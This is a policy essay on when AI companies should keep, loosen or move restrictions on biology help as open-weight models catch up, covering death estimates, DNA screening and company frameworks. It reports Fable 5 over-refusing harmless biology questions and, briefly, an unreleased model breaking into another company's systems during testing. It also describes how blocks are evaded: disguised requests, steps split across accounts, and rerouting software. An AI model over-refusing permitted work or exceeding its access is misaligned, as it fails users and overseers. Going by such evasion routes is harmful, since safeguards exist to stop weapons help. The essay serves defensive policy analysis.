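In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considered models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimated that publishing their weights would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. This is an average over many possible years. In most of them nobody would die this way, and in a few a pandemic would kill millions.

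The comparison is with a world where nobody publishes such a model and closed models have good safeguards. Greenblatt thinks publication would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic as lethal as COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. He says COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, so a rise of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. To get to 100,000, the rise has to be about 0.33 points, or some pandemics have to be worse than COVID-19.

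Greenblatt calls the estimate quite uncertain. It depends heavily on how many people want to commit bioterrorism and are at least slightly competent, and that number could change. One widely reported attack might inspire others, as he thinks has happened with mass shootings in the United States.

At 100,000 deaths a year, a four-month delay postpones about 33,000 deaths. A public restriction achieves roughly this if it withholds a closed model's help until an open-weight model matches it four months later. This holds only if the restriction works perfectly and the closed model would be as dangerous without it as a downloadable one. If the restriction stops only 90% of the harm, the figure falls to 30,000.

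Righetti's model gives a much lower number, with AI coaching causing about 12,000 extra deaths a year and a four-month delay postponing about 4,000 of them. The two estimates cover different scenarios, and an eightfold difference is not surprising when the inputs are this uncertain. Both assume that models help amateurs, which the laboratory trial was too small to confirm.

Despite his estimate, Greenblatt thinks that publishing models at this level probably does more good than harm. He puts the chance of AI systems eventually taking control from humans at roughly 30%, and he expects open weights to reduce that risk a little. Researchers outside the AI companies can study and modify a model they can download, and the public gets a clearer idea of what AI can do. Because the estimated loss of life is large and the benefit uncertain, he wouldn't campaign for publication, but he also advises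 people most worried about losing control of AI not to campaign against it.

His view would change if models could greatly speed up AI research or the development of new bioweapons. He also says the benefits of open weights would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

Greenblatt recommends strong safeguards on closed models, and public restrictions on those models don't prevent safety researchers from using open-weight ones. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument and still want companies to keep their restrictions during the lag.

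### The race with defences

Whether a delay prevents those deaths or only postpones them depends on when the defensive work starts. Suppose a defence takes 24 months to build. If work begins when the closed model first shows the danger, the defence is ready on the same date with or without the delay, so a four-month delay shortens the unprotected period from 24 months to 20 and prevents the deaths that would have occurred in those four months. But if governments wait until attackers have the open-weight model, the unprotected period still lasts 24 months, and the deaths are only postponed.

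In the better case, the saving is easy to calculate. Let D be the months from the first warning until the defence is ready, and L the months from the same warning until an open-weight model spreads the capability. The delay then removes this share of the unprotected period:

min(L, D) / D

The smaller of the two numbers goes on top because a delay that continues after the defence is ready removes nothing more.

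| Time to build the defence (D) | Capability spreads after 4 months | After 8 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 months | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| 24 months | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 48 months | 8% | 17% | 25% |

At Greenblatt's rate, immediate access would cause 200,000 expected deaths if the defence took two years. A four-month delay would prevent 33,000 of them, or 17%. If the defence took four years, the delay would still prevent 33,000 deaths, but out of 400,000.

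The formula treats protection as absent until the day it is complete, but real defences are put in place gradually. If protection instead grows steadily from nothing to complete over D months, the earliest months are the most dangerous, and the share removed is 1 − ((D − L) / D)². With L = 4 and D = 24, that is 31% instead of 17%. But attackers also need months to learn and prepare, so the earliest months are less dangerous than this version assumes.

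As long as L is shorter than D, the unprotected period lasts D − L months. Finishing the defence a month sooner therefore shortens this period by as much as delaying the open-weight model by a month. An earlier warning also helps, because L and D are both measured from the warning. If forecasters had noticed the danger two months before the closed model came out, defenders would have had six of the 24 months they needed before it spread.

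A constant lag delays each new capability only once. Suppose closed models gain one dangerous skill each January and open-weight models match it each May. After three years, open-weight models are still only four months behind the frontier, because the three delays do not add up to a year. Defences can accumulate, though. If screening takes two years to build and works against all three skills, it will already be in place when the third arrives.

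### DNA synthesis screening in the United States

People on all sides of this argument mention DNA screening as a defence. Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. A person with excellent advice from an AI model may still need to buy DNA from such a company. Greenblatt thinks much better screening could remove most of the risk from amateurs, but doubts it would be enough once AI can help substantially with research into new weapons.

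Screening of synthetic nucleic acid orders has been slow to arrive. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American efforts back to 2002, when scientists showed that poliovirus could be synthesised. Private firms wrote screening software in the mid-2000s, but its use was voluntary. In April 2024, the White House made buying from suppliers that screen orders a condition of federal funding for life sciences research, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. An executive order in May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace that framework.

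The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. They must verify their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked, and keep records for at least eight years. The suppliers and the firms that run the screening software must also report suspicious orders.

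Violators can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. NIST will also test the suppliers, whereas the 2024 framework largely relied on their own word.

The policy's main gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. It only encourages suppliers to screen everybody, and a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future administration can revise the policy, and NIST's duties depend on funding. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) relays experts' reactions from the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considers screening necessary but one tool among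 many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

Only Congress can extend the duty to all buyers. A bill from senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists a related House bill, introduced on 31 August and sent to committee. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the House bill with its Senate counterpart, pass the result early in the next Congress, and give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules. Even on that schedule, the rules would arrive around early 2028.

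AI companies are among those asking for such a law. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June 2026 open letter whose signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American DNA manufacturers. A company that runs a trusted-access tier has a particular reason to sign, because screening also works against people who have switched to a model the company doesn't control.

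### Screening in Europe, and how much time is left

Britain and the European Union had plans and drafts by the middle of 2026. Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026) reported in August that the British government planned to tighten controls on the use of AI in gene synthesis. The European Commission presented a draft Biotech Act in December 2025. Ministers agreed on the accompanying directive in June, according to Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026), but The Munich Eye's *EU Faces Scrutiny Over Biotech Competitiveness Measures* describes the act as still under intense discussion in July.

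American law could also affect European buyers. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that if the United States made screening a condition of selling to its market, foreign suppliers might adopt it for commercial reasons, without a treaty.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. The new American policy takes full effect in October 2027. If that policy counts as the defence, D is roughly 29 months.

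L depends on which model was good enough to be dangerous. If OpenAI's o3 was, L was about three months, because the retrained version of gpt-oss roughly matched o3 in August 2025, three months after Anthropic's warning. If it took a model as good as Opus 4, L was perhaps 14 months, until Kimi K3 came out in July 2026. The delay therefore removed between 10% and 48% of the unprotected period. In either case, the buffer that Toner described in 2025 has already run out, and the policy is not yet in force.

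It is also generous to call the defence finished when a policy covers only federally funded buyers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes what the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio would count as success by 2030: more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and 90% correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If those targets are met in January 2030, D is 56 months, and the same delays remove only 5% to 25%.

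A delay covers somewhat more of the wait for newer capabilities because the work is already under way. Anthropic said in August 2026 that Fable 5 could give malicious actors help they couldn't find elsewhere. October 2027 is 14 months after that, so a six-month lag would cover 43% of the wait.

### Detection, vaccines and Rosalind Biodefense

Screening can't stop every attack, and if one succeeds, the number of deaths depends on how soon somebody notices and how quickly treatments arrive. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) gives detection, attribution and response a chapter each, alongside prevention. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the US system structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat. In July, Britain adopted a new approach to monitoring for biological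 threats, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026).

Trusted-access tiers could speed up some of this work. They also let defenders use the model while the public waits. Without a tier, a classifier that blocks virology questions also blocks vaccine researchers. If a restriction delayed attackers and defenders by four months each, D and L would rise by the same amount and the unprotected period would be as long as before.

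OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme does this directly by giving vetted biodefence teams access to OpenAI's life-sciences models at the company's expense. The programme's biggest partner is a new British institute, the AI Biosecurity Lab. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced in October that the government would provide £100 million and that OpenAI and Anthropic had committed up to £200 million more. OpenAI's half consists of computing, credits for using its models, and access through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic's consists of credits, access and technical support. Up to two-thirds of the £300 million total is therefore the companies' own services. The lab will start with early detection of new threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments.

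The sum is small compared with what success would be worth. Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which includes the wider economic damage of a pandemic. Even with the lower value and Righetti's lower estimate of 12,000 extra deaths a year, achieving full protection one month sooner would be worth about $1 billion, more than twice the lab's total funding.

So far these are announcements. The closest thing to a result for defence is Anthropic's crop exercise, which produced only plans on paper and had no comparison group working without the model. Laboratory evidence is better for one early step in drug development, the design of protein binders, where Claude's success rate was well above the usual rate.

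A binder still has to become a drug that is safe, effective and available in large quantities. Suppose a treatment takes 24 months, with six spent on design and 18 on testing and manufacturing. If a frontier model halves the design stage, the treatment is ready after 21 months. If open-weight models catch up after four months, the period without a treatment falls from 20 months to 17. Trusted access therefore saves three months, almost as much as the four gained by restricting the model. Even if the model made design instantaneous, the treatment would still take 18 months.

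Cybersecurity provides a precedent. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave defenders early access to Claude Mythos to look for weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool. Kapoor and Narayanan call the project important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies often lack the staff to act on what such a tool finds. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly point out that known flaws in power grids and water systems can go unfixed for years.

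Publishing a fix can even help attackers, who can use models such as GLM-5.3 to exploit the flaw it reveals before the fix reaches users. Biodefence teams with early access to a model face a slower version of the same problem. They may find a promising vaccine within the buffer, but others have to test, manufacture and distribute it.

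## Deciding when to keep, loosen or move a tier

A delay of a few months can be very valuable, but to get it a company has to turn away people who mean no harm. When deciding whether to keep a public restriction, the company still has to weigh the harm it prevents against what those people lose.

### What Fable 5's block cost

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, it passed almost every biology question to a weaker model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the overblocking became a running joke. Users also complained that harmless requests triggered the safeguards, which stopped sessions mid-task.

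In August, Anthropic announced a revision that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Experts inside and outside the company had commented on the new rules, which describe in detail the harmless uses they exempt. Staff had also checked that the retrained classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic said it had blocked so much at first because misuse could be catastrophic and sophisticated attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. It presented the revision as a correction of errors and did not mention open-weight models.

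This kind of loosening makes sense however good open-weight models are, because explaining a blood test doesn't help an attacker. A company should do it before it considers lifting the block on dual-use work.

The 85% figure probably overstates how much the burden on users fell, because it gives a student's question the same weight as a drug developer's. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development, because it sent dual-use requests to Opus 5.

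How much those professionals lose depends on how much weaker the fallback is than the main model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific research but isn't specific to biology, Anthropic reports 24.7% for Fable 5, 29.0% for Opus 5 and 52.6% for Fable 5.1. A scientist moved from Fable 5 to Opus 5 lost nothing measurable on that test, but one moved from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5 loses almost half the score. (Anthropic tested both Fable models with their safeguards on, which probably lowered their scores.) Professionals can therefore lose more from a restriction even if the classifier stays the same, because the company improves its best model faster than its fallback.

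Anthropic also risks losing customers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different models, says in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. As demand grows among legitimate customers for software that avoids one company's blocks, developers will build more of it, and attackers can use it too.

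### What the companies' frameworks allow

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each published a framework that sets out when a model counts as dangerous and what the company will then do. The frameworks differ a lot in how much a rival's behaviour can change that response.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, has a clause for the case where another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements on three conditions:

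- It judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to back this up.

OpenAI included the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom, but it is a very weak limit when the rival model is open-weight. Nobody can enforce safeguards on a downloaded model, so almost any safeguard OpenAI kept would be more protective. The real limit is OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it was new.

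The clause may also change. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August, after an unreleased model broke into another company's systems during testing. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats rivals' models as one factor in deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Other factors include how well Google's own safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones. Google reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. An internal governance body has to approve the decision, and a model that reaches one of Google's critical thresholds also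 needs a safety case, a structured argument that it is safe enough to release. The framework's rules for accepting risk don't require Google to announce that a rival's model influenced the decision, or to stay more protective than the rival.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the strictest of the three about known biological weapons. Once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make these weapons, Anthropic plans to keep its protections, including classifiers and access controls for trusted users, at least as robust as they are now. It expects to follow this plan whatever other companies do. The plan is about how robust the protections are, so it seems to leave Anthropic free to change which harmless topics the classifier covers, as it did in August.

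Rivals can still affect Anthropic's broader decisions. If Anthropic judges that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its models add little, it must publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with competitors'. It must also explain the benefits of going ahead and how it pressed for regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the decision.

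None of this binds Anthropic permanently. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky points out in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals didn't make similar commitments. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI worries that other companies will use the policy's February 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep.

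All three companies use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous. Google compares the model with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, uses the tools of 2021, and Anthropic gives the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. The companies consider rivals' current models only when deciding how to respond. This is sensible because a new open-weight release can't make a dangerous model count as harmless, though it can make a block less useful. However, none of the companies names a test result that would show a rival had caught up in biology, so outsiders can't predict when a company would act.

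### Three rules for responding to open-weight models

A company could **keep the block** whatever open-weight developers release. It would not need to measure the capability gap, and it would still protect against people who never switch to an open-weight model. People who train other models on its outputs would still have no blocked answers to copy. Keeping the block too long is also easier to correct than lifting it too early, because the company can lift it the next day but can't take back help that an attacker has already received.

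But the company would keep turning scientists away even after nearly every serious attacker had found a substitute. It might also drive some suspicious users to models where nobody can monitor them.

Once an open-weight model equals a company's closed model in a subject such as virology, the company could give the public its full help with that subject. If an attacker can already get the same help from a downloaded model, withholding that help mostly hurts everyone else. OpenAI relied partly on a similar argument when it released gpt-oss, which Wallace and colleagues had compared with existing open-weight models.

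The weakness is in deciding that two models are equal. GLM-5.2 looks as good as some closed models on text questions about virology, but that doesn't show it could manage a long virology project as well as they could. A company that opened its model to all virology work on this evidence would release abilities that nobody had compared, and would also help people who would never have looked for GLM-5.2.

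**The company could keep blocking only what open-weight models can't yet do**, and let everyone have the kinds of help those models already give. Long agentic work is the obvious candidate to keep blocking, because a closed model's lead seems largest there. AISI's cyber tests showed that pattern, though there is less evidence for it in biology.

Fable's fallback to Opus 5 already works somewhat like this. Opus 5's virology scores are close to GLM-5.2's, so a person redirected by Fable's classifier gets a model with about as much virology knowledge as a good open-weight model. But Opus 5 still refuses some requests that GLM-5.2 would answer, because it has its own safeguards.

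This rule requires the company to distinguish a long project from a series of short questions. If a model can carry out a 30-step analysis alone, a user who knows the field could ask about the steps one at a time, perhaps from several accounts. Monitoring whole accounts would catch some of this. The rule also withholds what professional biologists want most, so they would still need a trusted-access tier. The company also has to move the boundary with every major open-weight release.

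### Four cases

We can use the formula to compare the rules. Suppose, as before, that an attacker has a 4% chance of success with the frontier model and 1% without AI, and that the restriction blocks 90% of attempts. Suppose also that an open-weight model gives a 2% chance when the gap is wide and 4% at parity. We call switching low if 20% of blocked people use an open-weight model effectively, and high if 90% do.

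When the company blocks only the help that goes beyond what open-weight models offer, it still provides the open-weight level of help itself. Anyone it blocks therefore has a 2% chance of a successful attack if the gap between its model and open-weight models is wide. The table shows how much successful attacks fall compared with unrestricted access.

| Case | Hold the block | Match by subject | Block only the lead |
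|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap, low switching | 63% | 63% | 45% |
| Wide gap, high switching | 47% | 47% | 45% |
| Parity, low switching | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| Parity, high switching | 7% | 0% | 0% |

**When the gap between the company's model and open-weight models is wide and few people switch, the company should keep the block.** The block protects most in this case, and giving everyone the open-weight level of help would reduce protection by 18 percentage points. The company can still block less legitimate work by making its classifier more precise and admitting more scientists to the tier.

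**Wide gap, high switching.** Most attackers already have the open-weight model's help, so the company loses only about two points by offering the same help to the public. Nearly all the protection comes from blocking the help that only the frontier model can give. Blocking only that extra help makes the most sense in this case, provided the company can tell which work involves it.

When an open-weight model matches the restricted one but most blocked people don't switch to it, both rules based only on capability fail badly. They lift a restriction that would still prevent 54% of successful attacks, which is more than it prevents when the capability gap is wide and switching is high.

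This policy is uncomfortable, though, because the protection could disappear as soon as somebody makes it easy to switch to an open-weight model. A reasonable compromise is to keep the public block but admit people to the tier more readily, since admitting them is also less risky when open-weight models are equally capable.

**At parity with high switching**, the block prevents only 7% of successful attacks, so the case for lifting it is strong. But 7% may not be negligible. If unrestricted access meant 14,000 expected deaths a year, Righetti's central estimate with AI coaching, the block would prevent nearly 1,000 of them. That estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. Delays to medical research also cause deaths, and nobody has compared those deaths with the ones the block would prevent on the same scale.

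Whether to keep the block may depend on how well the company can monitor users. With the block in place, blocked people have an average chance of success of 3.7%, because 90% of them switch to a downloaded model and have a 4% chance, while the rest have a 1% chance. Suppose that without the block they would all use the company's model and have a 4% chance if not caught. Lifting the block would then be safer than keeping it if the company caught more than 7.5% of them before they succeeded. If few blocked people would switch, the company would have to catch more than 60%. This calculation is too favourable to lifting the block, because attackers who worry about logs would keep using a downloaded model.

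Mistakes about parity can let through attacks that a tier would have prevented. Suppose the tests wrongly show parity and switching is high, but the open-weight model gives only a 3% chance of success. Holding the block would prevent 27% of successful attacks. Blocking only the lead would prevent 22.5%, if the company had correctly identified where it was still ahead. Matching by subject would prevent none, because the company would already have opened everything.

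A real company faces several of these cases at once. Open-weight models are close to the frontier on routine laboratory methods but further behind on specialised questions, and experts are more likely than beginners to switch to them. A single setting for all of biology will therefore be too strict or too loose in some areas. Companies would do better to decide separately for each subject and kind of work, based on the share of the attackers most likely to succeed who would switch, rather than the average across all attackers.

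Moving a tier means changing what it unlocks as these cases change. Help with routine methods might become available to everyone, while help with long virology projects stays limited to verified users. If the tier unlocks nothing in a subject beyond what open-weight models can do, and most attackers would switch to those models, the tier protects little there. The company should still refuse all requests for help with weapons, since refusing them takes almost nothing away from legitimate users.

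### Testing each major open-weight release

To know which case it is in, a company has to compare its model with each important open-weight release, using the same biology tests and the same settings. SecureBio argues for standard tests because two models' scores are comparable only if the testers ran both models in the same way. At least one test should require written answers and another should involve long tasks with tools, because open-weight models have come closest on short questions.

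The comparison should use the strongest version of each model that an attacker could plausibly get. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, with the best available settings and supporting software. If the company will release the weights, the framework also calls for considering further training. A company could test rivals' open-weight models the same way. OpenAI treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better ways to use it.

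With each result, the company should record which open-weight model it used as the baseline, along with the version, tools, date and cost to run. "The best open model" is not enough, because readers six months later will take it to mean a different model. The company should also keep a fixed baseline to track the total danger.

### Setting review triggers in advance

OpenAI and Google already set warning scores for their own models. OpenAI chooses "indicative thresholds" in advance, and Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may soon reach a dangerous level. A company could also set a score for open-weight models and review its public restriction when one of them reaches it. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also commits to recording foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. A company that blocks access could likewise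 record its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold.

A trigger based on one small test would fire too often. Suppose a company reviews its block whenever an open-weight model comes within five points on a test of about 100 questions. If the true gap is ten points and the score is near 56%, chance alone could bring the measured gap within five points about 23% of the time. Requiring the same result on two independent tests reduces that to about 5%. But it also makes the company slower to notice a real change: if the true gap has shrunk to two points, the chance of triggering a review falls from 67% to 45%. (Giving both models the same questions would reduce these errors somewhat.)

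Such a trigger should start a review rather than lift a block, because a test score says little about switching or about laboratory work. Other events should start one as well:

- A smaller open-weight model matches one that previously needed a server full of chips.
- Investigators find software that automatically sends blocked biology requests to other models.
- The company releases a new closed model, which may widen the gap again.
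- Six months pass without a review.

The last of these fits Anthropic's existing schedule, since Anthropic promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

If a new closed model scores lower in biology than its predecessor, reviewers should check for refusals before concluding that open-weight models have caught up. Fallbacks to another model are harder to spot because the tester still gets an answer. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, Opus 5 completed the biology tasks on which the safeguards intervened. An outsider who tested the public version of Fable on dual-use biology would therefore be measuring mostly Opus 5, and could conclude that open-weight models were much closer to the frontier than they are.

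An outdated comparison usually makes the closed model look further ahead than it is. The claim that people can't find a capability anywhere else should expire when the next major open-weight model comes out, unless the company repeats the test. Reviewers should also be suspicious when the two models' scores come from different versions of a test, or when only one model had to answer questions with images.

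Closed developers have an interest in whether open-weight models have caught up, since parity would let them sell biology help to more customers and a wide gap would support calls to restrict their rivals. Outside testers would help, but SecureBio notes that developers differ in how much access they give, often set the scope of the tests themselves, and don't have to act on the findings. A regulator could require the same tests from everyone and publish which results would lead to a review. SecureBio contrasts this kind of preparation with what happened in June 2026, when the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from Fable.

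If a review favours loosening a tier, the company should open one kind of work at a time and watch how people use it before opening the next.
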